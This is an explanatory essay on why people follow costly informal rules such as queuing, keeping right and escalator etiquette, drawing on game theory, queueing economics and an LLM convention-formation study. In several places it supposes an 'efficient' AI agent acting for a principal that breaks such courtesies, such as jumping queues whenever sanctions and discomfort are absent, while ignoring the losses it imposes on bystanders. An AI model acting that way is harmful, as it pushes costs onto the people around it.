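# Why efficient agents defect from costly informal social protocols

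## What informal protocols are and when it pays to follow one

An informal protocol is an unwritten or legally unenforced rule about how to behave towards others. For example, people keep to one side of a crowded pavement, join the back of a queue and thank a host after dinner. Each of these habits takes a little time or effort, and no court will punish people who stop. Philosophers, economists and legal scholars have long asked why people keep them up anyway. The question has recently become a practical one too, because AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as booking or buying, to reach a goal someone else has set) now encounter the same rules.

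Much of the vocabulary comes from the economic historian Douglass North. *Institutions* (North, 1991) describes institutions as constraints that people devise to structure political, economic and social life. Some are formal rules, such as constitutions, laws and property rights. The rest are informal constraints, such as sanctions, taboos, customs, traditions and codes of conduct. Formal rules are the ones the law enforces, so a rule written in an etiquette manual is still informal.

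People who keep right, wait in line or thank a host all give up something small to follow a rule, but the consequences of breaking these rules differ. A driver on the wrong side of the road risks a collision, and most drivers would keep right even without the law that requires it. A queue jumper gets served sooner and perhaps gets some hard looks. A guest who sends no thanks may never notice any consequence.

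### Conventions, social norms and internalised norms

A convention is a rule each person wants to follow as long as the others follow it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, and it is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026). Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people have several ways of matching their actions to mutual benefit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two friends want to have dinner together and can go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't, and neither cares which restaurant it is. If one friend is going to Luigi's, the other can only lose by going to Fabio's. Both going to Luigi's is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Both going to Fabio's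 is another.

Lewis defines a convention as an equilibrium of this sort in a recurring situation, with some further conditions. Everyone conforms and expects everyone else to, people rank the possible outcomes roughly the same way, and if all but one person conform, everyone wants that last person to conform too. A different rule must also have been workable, as driving on the left is in Britain. Finally, all of this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

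Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's definition of convention, and Margaret Gilbert's objection bears directly on courtesies. She imagined a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after a dinner party, although few members still send them. On Lewis's account, the convention doesn't exist because too few people conform. Gilbert thinks this is wrong, and many readers will agree that a guest can feel he ought to write the note even where hardly anyone does. Lewis did argue that conventions tend to become norms, since people reproach anyone who acts against his own preferences and everyone else's. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, because rational agents could keep up a Lewisian convention without ever reproaching anyone.

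That missing "ought" is central to social norms. A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not, often against their immediate interest. Cristina Bicchieri gives the fullest definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*. In her account, a social norm exists when enough people know that a rule applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it if enough others follow it and enough others expect them to. Some people also need the prospect of a sanction, a penalty others impose for breaking the rule, which can range from a glare to exclusion.

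For Bicchieri, the deeper difference between conventions and social norms is that conventions serve people whose interests largely coincide, while social norms deal with situations where interests conflict but people can still gain jointly. Her main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting from a shared rule means breaking it because you gain by doing so. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. A lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each person does better by defecting whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

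On this account, a norm of cooperation changes what its followers want. Someone who follows the norm and expects others to do the same ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting alone, and cooperating alone last. Between two such people, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, along with mutual defection. But a follower who meets a defector may go back to the original ranking, and Bicchieri points to repeated-game experiments in which cooperation starts high and drops steeply once some players defect.

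Edna Ullmann-Margalit had made a similar distinction in the 1970s. In *The Emergence of Norms*, she treated norms as possible solutions to problems built into certain kinds of interaction: prisoner's dilemmas, coordination problems and situations of inequality, where a norm helps the better-placed party stay better placed. According to Sunstein's review of the book, *Where Do Norms Come From?*, she put etiquette among the coordination norms. Bicchieri would class much of etiquette as social norms instead, because people feel entitled to courtesies such as a greeting from an acquaintance in the street and resent their absence. Her view seems to fit thanking a host better, because a host who gets no thanks has not suffered a failure of coordination.

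An internalised norm is a rule a person follows even when no one is watching, because breaking it feels wrong. Ullmann-Margalit often speaks of social pressure, which leaves open what people would do without it, and Sunstein pressed her on this. He thinks most people would still follow prisoner's-dilemma norms, such as paying their taxes. In Bicchieri's examples, though, a traveller who tips at a motorway diner he will never visit again may leave nothing in a foreign country, even where the bill does not include service. People seem more likely to follow an internalised norm when their surroundings remind them of it.

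### The compliance accounting

Whatever kind of rule it is, the decision to follow it comes down to a comparison. An agent complies when

*C* < *L* + *p* × *S* + *F* + *D*

Here *C* is the cost of compliance, or what the agent gives up by following the rule. *L* is what it would lose immediately by deviating, even if no one punished it. The expected sanction is the probability *p* of a sanction times its size *S*. *F* is the lost value of future dealings, and *D* is the discomfort of breaking the rule.

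Most of the right-hand side comes from law and economics. Posner and Rasmusen's *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* distinguishes six kinds of sanction, all of which belong in the calculation. It uses the word "sanction" broadly enough to include accidents and guilt.

| Kind of sanction in Posner and Rasmusen | Example | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | A driver on the wrong side hits another car | *L* |
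| Guilt | A thief feels bad though nobody will catch him | *D* |
| Shame | A professor feels lowered before colleagues who say nothing | *D* |
| Informational | Casual clothes at an interview suggest a candidate does not care about the job | *F* |
| Costly, by one person | A husband divorces an unfaithful wife | *p* × *S* |
| Costly, by many people | A community stops inviting a divorced man to dinner | *p* × *S* |

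An employer who turns away a badly dressed candidate is avoiding what looks like a poor hire. Posner and Rasmusen note that this informational sanction has a negative cost to the person who applies it. It needs no public spirit, so it belongs with future dealings rather than with costly punishment. Such punishment is harder to come by, because someone has to be willing to bear the cost. Corsican norms of vengeance dealt with this problem by having the community ostracise anyone who failed to avenge an injury.

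The size of *F* depends on the setting. North argued that people who want to maximise their wealth will usually find cooperation worthwhile when they deal with each other repeatedly, know each other's past conduct and are few in number. Cooperation becomes hard to sustain when the game has a known end, information is lacking or there are many players. The favourable conditions hold in a village shop but not in a railway station. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017) points out that queues produce reliable order among strangers who are unlikely to meet again, which is difficult to explain with any theory that relies on *F*.

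Economists treat discomfort as a cost like any other. In *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2026) count the guilt and shame of people who break a law among that law's social costs. The prospect of those feelings also deters people from breaking the law, and Ayres and colleagues argue that this saves the state some expense on enforcement.

Posner and Rasmusen describe a case where the capacity for guilt makes a person richer. An employer would pay a young man 40 for work worth 50 to the employer. Once hired, he could steal 30 without detection, which would leave him with 70 minus his guilt, *G*, and the employer with a loss of 20. If *G* is below 30, he would steal, so an employer who can see what sort of person he is does not hire him, and he gets nothing. If *G* is above 30, he stays honest and keeps his 40, the employer makes 10, and he never feels the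 guilt. An agent without a discomfort term therefore does better in each single decision about whether to steal, but can do worse overall if others can see that it lacks one and choose their partners accordingly.

Bicchieri would object to this accounting. She argues that much compliance is automatic, and that people often follow norms without any obvious incentive or personal commitment. She also doesn't think guilt is their motive. Some people fear punishment and some want to please, but others accept that the expectations placed on them are legitimate, and guilt at a violation makes sense only once they have accepted that. The accounting includes this acceptance in *D*, which is crude as psychology. This matters less when predicting an agent that is indifferent to both guilt and legitimacy, because *D* is then zero under either description.

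### A shopper with ten minutes to save

Suppose a shopper could save ten minutes by slipping in near the front of a queue. The numbers here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. His waiting cost is 30 cents a minute, so obeying the rule costs him 3 dollars. Jumping causes him no immediate loss, because the till works just as well for him out of turn. There is an even chance that somebody objects, and he would pay 2 dollars to avoid the scene, so the expected sanction is 1 dollar. He will probably never see these people again, so future dealings with them are worth 10 cents to him. He was brought up to wait his turn, and he would pay 4 dollars to avoid the discomfort of jumping.

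| Terms in force | Expected sanction | Future dealings | Discomfort | Total | Against a saving of 3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 5.10 | Waits |
| No sanction | 0 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 4.10 | Waits |
| No discomfort | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.10 | Jumps |
| Neither | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | Jumps |

The shopper's discomfort is enough to make him wait even if nobody ever objected. He would stop waiting only if it fell below $1.90. If the odds of an objection were even, a shopper who felt no discomfort would wait only if an objection cost him more than $5.80. If it still cost only $2, he would not wait even if an objection were certain.

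Changing the other terms can also change his choice. If he has a train to catch and each minute is worth 60 cents, jumping the queue saves him 6 dollars, so he does it despite his upbringing. In a village shop where the owner sets aside scarce goods for customers she likes, *F* alone might exceed 3 dollars, and he would wait even if he had no conscience.

### Which rules still pay without punishment or conscience

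This suggests sorting informal protocols by whether a person would still do best to comply if the sanction and discomfort terms were zero and everyone else acted in their own interest. A protocol that meets this test is self-enforcing, since people have reason to follow it even if nobody makes a sacrifice to punish violators. *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (North, 1990) briefly makes the same point, that enforcement poses no problem when living up to an agreement is in the other party's interest.

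When everyone else keeps right, each person does better by keeping right too, because the risk of a collision far outweighs any gain from crossing over. The rule is therefore stable once people follow it. Keeping left would also be stable, so a newcomer still has to find out which side the locals use.

Whether it pays to thank a host depends on whether the guest could be invited again. Suppose a thank-you note takes five minutes, worth 1.50 dollars at the shopper's rate. If hosts prefer grateful company, and a note raises the chance of another invitation by five percentage points, then a guest who values such an evening at 40 dollars gains 2 dollars by writing, which is more than the time is worth. A guest about to emigrate gains nothing. Bicchieri raises the same difficulty about a neighbour's favours, asking why someone about to move to another town should return them.

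The queue fails the test badly in the shopper's case, because jumping it saves 3 dollars and puts only 10 cents of future dealings at risk. But the test excludes only punishment that leaves the punisher worse off. An incumbent, a person already in the queue when someone tries to enter ahead of them, may close the gap to keep her own place. If enough incumbents do this for their own benefit, the jumper gets no further forward and saves nothing. Whether self-interest can sustain a queue therefore depends on what the people already in it stand to gain from their own actions.

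### Efficient for the agent, efficient for the group

An efficient agent here means one that takes whichever action best serves its goal after weighing the drawbacks, and gives a rule no weight beyond the consequences of following or breaking it. It need not be selfish, since its goal may include other people's welfare. An AI agent normally takes its goal from a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. If the principal wants a place in a full gym class, an efficient agent gives weight to the other people on the waiting list only to the extent that the principal cares about them or they can cause trouble.

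Group efficiency, by contrast, is the sum of the gains and losses of everyone affected. In Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma, defecting is efficient for each agent but inefficient for the pair. Two cooperators get 6 between them. If one defects, that agent gains 1 but the total falls to 4. If the other then defects too, that agent also gains 1 and the total falls to 2.

Even when a rule is self-enforcing, the risk to the person who breaks it may be too weak a deterrent. Posner and Rasmusen observe that drunk drivers sometimes end up on the wrong side of the road partly because they ignore the danger to other people.

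Following the rule does not always serve the group, however. One tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* traces to the economists Kenneth Arrow and George Akerlof, explains norms as efficient means to social welfare. Another explains them as equilibria, which can be poor ones. A society can be stuck with an inferior rule because switching is too difficult, as with the many English spellings, like "though", that nobody would choose afresh. Some breaches also do more good than harm, which is why Posner and Rasmusen expect sensible parents to instil guilt in moderation. Whether the shopper's queue-jumping is one of those depends on how much the people he passes lose, which he leaves out of his own calculation.

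## What a queue costs and who pays when someone jumps it

A queue rule determines how long each person waits. As long as the clerk keeps working, reordering the line changes those waits but not the amount of work. Suppose five people are in line and each needs four minutes at the counter. The first waits 0 minutes, the second 4, and so on up to 16 for the fifth, for a total of 40 minutes. If the fifth person moves to the front, she saves 16 minutes and the four people she passes each wait 4 minutes longer, so the total is still 40. If waiting costs everyone 30 cents a minute, she gains $4.80 and the four lose $1.20 each. Anyone behind her original place waits as long as before.

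### Slips, skips and fair shares

In 1987 the operations researcher Richard Larson named both sides of such an overtaking. A person who reaches the counter before someone who arrived earlier makes a skip, and the person she passes suffers a slip. The woman in the example makes four skips, and the four people she passes suffer one slip each. Slips and skips also happen when nobody misbehaves, for instance when one supermarket line moves faster than another.

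Counting slips is simple, but it treats every overtaking alike. Someone who lets through a customer with one parcel suffers one slip, and so does someone stuck behind a customer with thirty. *A resource-allocation queueing fairness measure* (2004) therefore proposes a measure that depends both on seniority, meaning how long a person has already been there, and on how much service each person needs. Raz, Levy and Avi-Itzhak (2008), in *Class Treatment in Queueing Systems*, used this measure to study queues that give some customers priority. It rests on an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls, that equally needy members of a group should share its resources equally. If *N* people are present, each deserves 1/*N* of the clerk's time at that moment. A customer's score is

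*D* = service received − the sum of the shares due while the customer was present

A positive score means the customer got more than a fair share. The scores of all customers average zero, so favouring one customer lowers other customers' scores. The unfairness of the whole queue is the average of the squared scores.

Suppose Ruth and Tom walk into a post office together. Ruth's passport form takes ten minutes and Tom's parcel takes one. If the clerk sees Ruth first, she gets ten minutes of service when her fair share of that time was five, so she scores +5. Tom was due five minutes while she was at the counter and one more once he was alone, but he gets only one in total, so he scores −5. If the clerk sees Tom first, he scores +0.5 and Ruth −0.5. Seeing Tom first therefore lowers the average squared score from 25 to 0.25.

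It seems fair, then, to favour the shorter of two requests that arrive together, and *Analysis of a Queueing Fairness Measure* lists this among the properties a fairness measure should have. It also seems fair to respect seniority, and the two principles conflict when the longer request arrived first. Suppose Ruth, whose request takes nine minutes longer than Tom's, has been waiting while the clerk served an earlier customer, and Tom comes in just as the clerk becomes free. By the formula, seeing Tom first is still fairer until Ruth has waited nine minutes, after which seeing her first is fairer. On this measure, a minute of seniority therefore makes up for a minute of extra work.

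First come, first served ranks people only by when they arrived. Raz and colleagues prove that any rule that ignores the length of requests and lets the clerk finish each one favours people with long requests. Their calculations for two classes of customer show that giving short requests priority is fairer than first come, first served in many cases, but not all.

### Short requests and the cμ rule

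First come, first served can also waste time. If Ruth reaches the post office just ahead of Tom, he waits ten minutes while she is served. If they swapped places, she would wait one minute while he was served. The clerk works for eleven minutes either way, but the swap cuts total waiting from ten minutes to one. If each minute of waiting costs 30 cents, Tom gains $3 and Ruth loses 30 cents.

The general version is the *c*μ rule, under which the clerk always takes the person with the highest *c* × μ. Here *c* is the person's waiting cost per minute, and μ (the Greek letter mu) is the service rate, or the number of requests like theirs the clerk could complete in a minute. The rule follows from comparing two neighbours in a line, A and B. If A goes first, B waits 1/μ_A minutes, at a cost of *c*_B/μ_A. If B goes first, A's wait costs *c*_A/μ_B. Putting A first costs less when *c*_B/μ_A < *c*_A/μ_B,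 or equivalently when *c*_A × μ_A > *c*_B × μ_B. Any line that breaks the rule contains two neighbours who could swap places and lower the total cost.

Ruth's *c* × μ is 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03, and Tom's is 0.30 × 1 = 0.30. Ruth should go first only if her time is worth more than $3 a minute. When every request takes equally long, the rule orders people by waiting cost alone.

People who ask to cut in tend to appeal to one of these two quantities. Allon and Hanany's *Cutting in Lines* (2011) mentions airport passengers who ask to go ahead because they might miss a flight, and customers who "just have a short question". The passengers are claiming a high *c*, and the customers a high μ. If the claim is true, letting the person cut in lowers the total cost of waiting.

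The person at the counter can't easily check such claims, though, and a waiting cost is especially hard to observe. The rule is also hard on people like Ruth, who could wait while one parcel after another arrives and goes ahead of her. Whether customers would follow the rule without a manager depends on what each gains by letting others pass.

Payment is one way to deal with the problem of false claims. Suppose waiting costs a man 60 cents a minute and each of the four people ahead of him 30 cents a minute, and everyone takes four minutes to serve. Moving to the front is worth $9.60 to him and costs each of them $1.20. If he pays each of them between $1.20 and $2.40, all five are better off. *Trading places* compares two auctions that let customers exchange positions this way and finds that both can reduce total waiting costs. According to *A Market for Time* (2003), however, people in real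 queues rarely trade places, even when the existing order is inefficient.

### Waiting at the back also delays people

A customer who joins the back of the line also delays those who arrive later. In *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, Naor (1969) worked out how this affects queue length. In his model, customers arrive at random at a single counter, see how many people are there, and either join or leave for good. The service is worth *R* to each customer, a minute in the queue costs *C*, and the clerk takes 1/μ minutes on average to serve someone. A newcomer who finds *i* people there expects to spend (*i* + 1)/μ minutes in the queue, so she joins if *R* is at least (*i* + 1) × *C*/μ.

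Suppose the service is worth $12 and takes four minutes on average, and each minute a customer spends there costs them 30 cents. Each person in the queue then adds $1.20 to a newcomer's expected cost, so people keep joining until there are ten. If a new customer arrives every four minutes on average, the best limit for customers as a whole is four. Under Naor's formula, their combined net gain is about $108 an hour with a limit of four and $74 with a limit of ten, even though one arrival in five leaves unserved under the lower limit, compared with one in eleven under the higher.

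Naor saw a sign of the problem in the fact that a newcomer's decision doesn't depend on how often others arrive, although a person who joins in a busy place delays more people. He proposed capping the queue or charging a toll. In this example, a toll of more than $6 and up to $7.20 would make people stop joining at four. An operator who kept the toll as profit would often set it too high, making the queue too short.

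In 1985 Refael Hassin showed that changing the order of service could replace the toll. The underlying problem, he said in *To queue or not* (2008), is that people in lines think about themselves and ignore their effect on others. Under his scheme, which *A Characterization of Optimal Queueing Regimes* (2024) summarises, each newcomer goes straight to the counter and interrupts whoever is there. Everybody therefore joins, and the person at the back has to decide when to give up. Everyone ahead of him and everyone still to arrive will go first, so the only wait he adds by staying is his own, and he leaves when the queue grows beyond the social optimum.

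A person at the back could cheat by walking off, coming back as a newcomer and going straight to the front. Readers raised this at once when the economist Steven Landsburg proposed a similar scheme for drinking fountains. In the comments under his *How to Organize a Waiting Line*, Landsburg agrees that someone has to enforce a ban on leaving and re-entering, which he thinks is easier for a telephone queue that can block repeat calls. He also suggests putting newcomers second to last. The last person still delays nobody, but if he left and came back, he would land directly in front of the person who had been just ahead of him, and that person would probably notice.

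First come, first served looks even worse when people can choose when to arrive. In *The Curse of the First-in-first-out Queue Discipline*, Platz and Østerdal (2017) consider a service that opens at a fixed time, such as a doctor's telephone line in the morning. Nobody can queue before it opens. A large number of identical people want service early and dislike waiting. Among all rules that never leave the server idle while someone is waiting, first come, first served gives people the lowest welfare in equilibrium, and last come, first served gives them the highest.

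Suppose a surgery needs an hour to answer all its morning calls, and each minute before a caller gets through costs him 10 cents, plus another 30 cents if he spends it on hold. Under first come, first served, half the callers ring at the moment the line opens. Nobody rings for the next twenty minutes, and the rest ring at an even rate over the remaining forty. The last caller doesn't hold, but he gets through an hour after opening, which costs him $6. In equilibrium everyone else must do equally well on average, or people would change their calling times. So the early callers also lose an average of $6, because time on hold cancels out what they gain from getting through sooner.

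Under last come, first served, ringing early no longer secures a place. People spread their calls evenly over 48 minutes, and the surgery answers four out of five immediately. The average loss falls to $4.80. If callers could arrive exactly as fast as the surgery could answer them, nobody would wait on hold and the average loss would be $3.

The remaining fifth of callers may dislike this, since an unlucky person who rings at opening time has to hold for the full hour while everyone who rang later goes ahead. Platz and Østerdal argue that the rule is fair beforehand, because everyone faces the same odds, but accept that it may cause envy afterwards. Their ranking assumes that callers are identical and that each minute on hold is equally bad.

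None of this does much to excuse a lone queue jumper. Last come, first served helps because people know the rule in advance and change when they arrive or leave. One person who pushes in at a bakery gives nobody else a reason to come later.

### Time in line as a price

One reader objected that Landsburg's scheme would make willingness to wait worthless as a currency. Economists often treat waiting as a payment. *Essays on Strategic Queueing* (Alves, 2016) describes the queue as a rationing mechanism that usually works alongside a price and sometimes replaces it. The classic treatment is Barzel's *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (1974).

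Suppose a theatre gives away a fixed number of tickets, one per person, that would have sold out at exactly $12. Clemson University's *Queuing Lines and Lists*, a set of lecture notes on Barzel's theory, gives the equilibrium wait as

*t* = *P*/*w*

where *P* is the price that would have cleared the market and *w* is the cost of a person's time. At 30 cents a minute the wait is 40 minutes. Someone who values a ticket at $15 joins the line and someone who values it at $8 stays at home, just as they would if tickets cost $12. Hiring a second clerk wouldn't shorten the wait. The line would move faster, but it would also be longer.

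The line therefore gives tickets to the people who want them most if everyone's time costs the same. When it doesn't, people compare the value of the ticket with their own cost of waiting. The 40-minute wait costs $4 for a student whose time is worth 10 cents a minute and $80 for a surgeon whose time is worth $2 a minute, so the student may get a ticket that the surgeon wants more. But lines don't always favour people with low incomes. If demand for the good rises steeply enough with income, most people in line will be well off.

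Waiting sorts people in this way only because it costs them something. If a minute cost everyone 0.3 cents, the equilibrium wait for a $12 ticket would be 4,000 minutes, or nearly three days. If waiting cost nothing, no wait would be long enough to put anyone off. The sorting also fails if only some of those in line can wait at almost no cost, as software agents may be able to, because they can outlast people who want the tickets more.

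Another drawback of queuing is that nobody receives the 40 minutes a buyer spends waiting, whereas the theatre receives the $12 she pays. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, found a similar loss where people competed by speed. In data on more than 73,000 homestead claims, settlers raced faster when the land was better or racing was cheaper, which implies that they used up potential gains from the free land in getting there first.

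A waiting list avoids some of this waste because people can do other things while they wait. In the waiting-list model that the Clemson notes describe, delay harms people because the good loses value before it arrives. A person joins if the value left after the expected wait exceeds the cost of joining.

### When a second counter opens

Respecting the order of arrival also has advantages. In *Switching Queues, Cultural Conventions, and Social Welfare*, Stark, Budzinski and Kosiorowski (2019) look at a line of people in front of a counter that is about to open. A light shows that a second counter will open at the same moment. Each person needs one minute of service, can switch once, and wants only to finish as soon as possible. Nobody else arrives.

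If people who switch keep their original order, the queue splits evenly between the two lines. The first person stays. The second would be second in the old line but first in the new one, so she moves. The third would be second in either, and in the model, people stay when they are indifferent. The same reasoning applies to everyone behind them, so every other person moves. The two lines differ by at most one person, which gives the shortest possible total wait.

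Now suppose the order in the new line is random. In a line of 30, an equilibrium has the first ten people staying and the other twenty moving. The tenth person stays because he would be one of 21 in the new line, where his average position would be eleventh. Those who moved have an average position of 10.5, and would be eleventh at best if they went back. So nobody wants to switch, although the new line is twice as long as the old one. Customers take about 8.8 minutes on average to leave, compared with 8 if the lines were equally long.

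Stark and colleagues find that whenever the line is long, about a third of people stay and two thirds move. With more than seven people, a random order never produces the social optimum. They write that this penalises the population harshly, but in a long line the average wait is only about 11 percent longer. Their evidence that real shoppers follow these two conventions is thin. It comes from informal observations over one week in an Austrian supermarket, where people kept their order, and an American one, where they did not.

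This result is consistent with Platz and Østerdal's. At the doctor's surgery, a rule that rewards early arrival makes people ring too soon. In the supermarket, everyone has already arrived, so the promise of an earlier place can't make anyone come sooner. The convention instead lets each person work out where he would stand after switching queues, which is enough to make self-interested people spread out evenly.

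### When jumping is a transfer, a loss or a gain

The shopper who could save ten minutes by cutting in near the front didn't count other people's losses. Suppose he passes five people who each need two minutes of service and whose waiting costs them 30 cents a minute each. He gains ten minutes times his own waiting cost per minute. Together, they lose $1.50 for each minute his service takes.

| The shopper's situation | He gains | The others lose | Net effect |
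|---|---|---|---|
| He needs two minutes, as they do | $3.00 | $3.00 | 0 |
| He needs six minutes | $3.00 | $9.00 | −$6.00 |
| He needs thirty seconds | $3.00 | $0.75 | +$2.25 |
| He needs two minutes and has a train to catch, so his time is worth 60 cents a minute | $6.00 | $3.00 | +$3.00 |

Jumping the queue is a pure transfer when the jumper has the same service time and waiting cost as the people he passes. It is a net loss when his *c* × μ is lower than theirs and a net gain when it is higher. This assumes that he would otherwise have waited at the back, that the shop can serve everyone, and that nobody else changes what they do.

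If the jumper would otherwise have gone home, his two minutes at the counter add to the wait of everybody behind him. Fifteen people together lose $9 worth of time, so the jump is a net loss unless his errand is worth more than $9 to him after subtracting the value of his own time. If the shop is giving away a limited number of tickets, the last person who would have got one leaves with nothing. If that ticket is worth $8 to the jumper and $15 to the person who misses out, they are together $7 worse off. And if people come to expect jumping, they may start to arrive earlier or crowd towards a new counter, which wastes time even on days when nobody jumps.

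The shopper gains $3 in each of the first three rows of the table. An efficient agent that cares only about his time would therefore treat all three jumps the same, even though one leaves the group $6 worse off and another leaves it $2.25 better off.

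## Rules that hold because breaking them hurts the breaker

Unlike a queue jumper, a driver who strays onto the wrong side of a busy road hurts himself as well as other people. Suppose two drivers approach each other. Each can keep left or right, and a collision lowers each driver's payoff by 100. The table lists driver A's payoff first.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
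| A keeps right | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |

The drivers are in a Nash equilibrium when both keep left or both keep right, because either would lose 100 by switching alone. *Spontaneous order* (Collins, 2013) describes a third equilibrium, in which each driver picks a side at random with even odds. Neither can do better by settling on a side, but they crash half the time. This equilibrium is also fragile, because once slightly more than half of drivers keep right, everyone does better by keeping right.

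A selfish driver keeps right without any sanction when everyone else does, even if the left side has a smoother surface that is worth 1 to him. In the compliance accounting, *C* is then 1 and *L* is 100. He would still keep right if he expected only 51 percent of oncoming drivers to do so. His average loss would be 49 if he kept right and 50 if he kept left (51 minus the 1 he gains from the smoother surface).

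### How a convention starts and lasts

A newcomer can't work out which side to use from these payoffs. Lewis's answer was that people follow precedent. If two friends met at Luigi's last week, each has some reason to expect the other there tonight, and that is reason enough to go, even if they first chose Luigi's by accident.

Lewis's definition also required common knowledge, but the economist H. Peyton Young showed that people can reach a convention without it. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) models different people playing the same coordination game many times. Each person knows only part of what others have done in the past and chooses the best reply to that, apart from occasional mistakes. A driver who has heard about five recent encounters, in four of which the oncoming car kept right, will keep right too. Her choice then becomes a precedent that other drivers may hear about.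 A chance run of such choices can lead a whole population to keep to the same side.

If nobody ever made mistakes, either side could become the convention, and the population would stay with whichever it reached. Bokrantz explains in an essay on the model that if people make rare mistakes, only some equilibria remain likely in the long run. Very rarely, enough mistakes happen at about the same time to make the other side the best reply, and the population switches. Typically one convention prevails almost all the time, and in a simple game with two options it is the one that takes more mistakes to dislodge.

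### Why a group can stay on a poor rule

The hardest convention to dislodge isn't always the best one. Young's dictionary entry *Social Norms* (2007) gives the example of two goods that people can use as money or jewellery. Money is useful only if others accept it, but jewellery is useful whatever others do. Suppose coins are worth 10 as money and 1 as jewellery, while shells are worth 4 and 5. People in a society that uses coins get 11 each, and those in one that uses shells get 9.

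If a share *q* of the population uses coins, a person can expect 10*q* + 1 from coins and 4(1 − *q*) + 5 from shells, so she chooses coins only if *q* is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. A coin society switches to shells once 43 percent of people use shells by mistake, while a shell society switches to coins only once 57 percent use coins, so shells prevail in the long run. With two goods, the one with the higher *a* + 2*b* prevails, where *a* is its value as money and *b* its value as jewellery, although people's actual payoff is *a* + *b*.

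Everyone in the shell society might prefer coins, but a person who switched alone would find nobody to trade with. Young thinks societies often get stuck this way, because norms grow out of accident and precedent rather than choice. He doubts, for example, that pushing is better than queuing, yet in some places people push. Neighbouring societies can also settle on different conventions. Young's *The Economics of Convention* (1996) mentions that New South Wales and Victoria long had different rail gauges, which forced a mechanical switch for every train between Sydney and Melbourne.

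### Standing on the right at Holborn

London Underground has asked passengers to stand on the right of escalators and walk on the left since it installed its first ones in 1911. The reverse would work equally well. But keeping one side free for walkers can waste space on a long escalator that few people want to climb.

In *Report on Holborn Pilot for Standing on Both Sides of Escalators*, Harrison, Kukadia and colleagues (2016) calculated how much capacity is lost by reserving one side for walking at Holborn station, where the escalators rise about 24 metres. An escalator there moves 112.5 steps a minute. People who stand tend to leave an empty step in front of them, so a standing side carries about 56 passengers a minute. A walking side could carry 62.5, but the team estimated that only 40 percent of passengers would walk up that far, which reduces the figure to 25. Standing on one side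 and walking on the other therefore carries about 81 passengers a minute, while standing on both sides would carry 112.5.

For three weeks in late 2015, staff at Holborn station asked passengers to stand on both sides of the escalator between 8.30 and 9.30 on weekday mornings. They began with one escalator and extended this to all three "up" escalators by the third week. The last escalator to change carried 12,745 people during the test hours in the second week and 16,220 in the third, a rise of 27 percent. Transport for London's *London Underground to pilot new escalator arrangement at Holborn Tube station* gives the averages as roughly 2,500 and 3,250 people a morning.

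Some of this increase may have come from extra passengers. The escalator mainly serves the Piccadilly line, which had fewer cancelled trains in the third week than in the second (23 against 36, adding up the daily 9 a.m. counts). But other evidence also suggests that standing-only escalators carry more people. Staff had been holding back crowds several times a week before the tests, but did so on only one day during them. In a six-month trial that began in 2016, standing-only escalators carried an average of 151 passengers a minute, compared with 115 on an ordinary one, according to Londonist's *The Results Of The Holborn Standing-Only Escalator Trial Are In*.

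Passengers in the first trial became more cooperative each week, and some regulars deliberately stood on the left to help. Others hated it, and one man pushed a child aside to keep walking. As soon as the tests ended, people went back to the old rule. Young's model would predict this, since a few hours at one station gave passengers very few new precedents compared with those they met everywhere else. After the second trial, CIBSE Journal reported that the Underground had no plans to try the scheme more widely.

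People who like to walk benefit from the old rule at Holborn, so this is not a pure case of a group stuck on a rule that nobody wants. The old rule can also be better on shorter escalators. According to a survey at Canary Wharf, where the escalators rise 10 metres, making everyone stand would cut the number of passengers carried by about 10 percent at busy times.

The escalator rule doesn't fully enforce itself either. When a long queue forms for the right-hand side, someone who wants to stand can get to the top sooner by standing on the left. The main deterrent is the annoyance of the people behind him. Harrison and colleagues were concerned enough about that annoyance to drop a plan for uniformed staff to block the left side, although volunteers in plain clothes later blocked it. An efficient agent that didn't mind the annoyance would stand on the left, and at Holborn in the rush hour this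 would probably shorten the queue for everyone else who wanted to stand.

### Conventions among language models

Young's model assumes very little about the players, so software might form conventions too. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random and asked each copy to pick a name from a list of ten letters. Both copies gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each saw only its own last five encounters. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise its own points and didn't mention any wider group.

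The team ran the game with three versions of Meta's Llama and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models. Every model's populations came to agree on a single name, and all but the oldest model's did so by about round 15. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. The agents mostly repeated what had worked. In a version with two names, a Llama 3.1 agent kept its first choice after a match 99.4 percent of the time and changed it after a mismatch 97.3 percent of the time.

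The payoffs didn't favour any letter, and when the choice was between Q and M, individual agents showed no significant preference on their first turn. But all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 settled on M, as did 26 of 40 populations of Claude. The bias appeared once agents had a mixed record to interpret. For example, a Llama 3.1 agent that had failed to match twice leaned towards M whichever letter it had tried first, and each such choice made M more common in other agents' memories.

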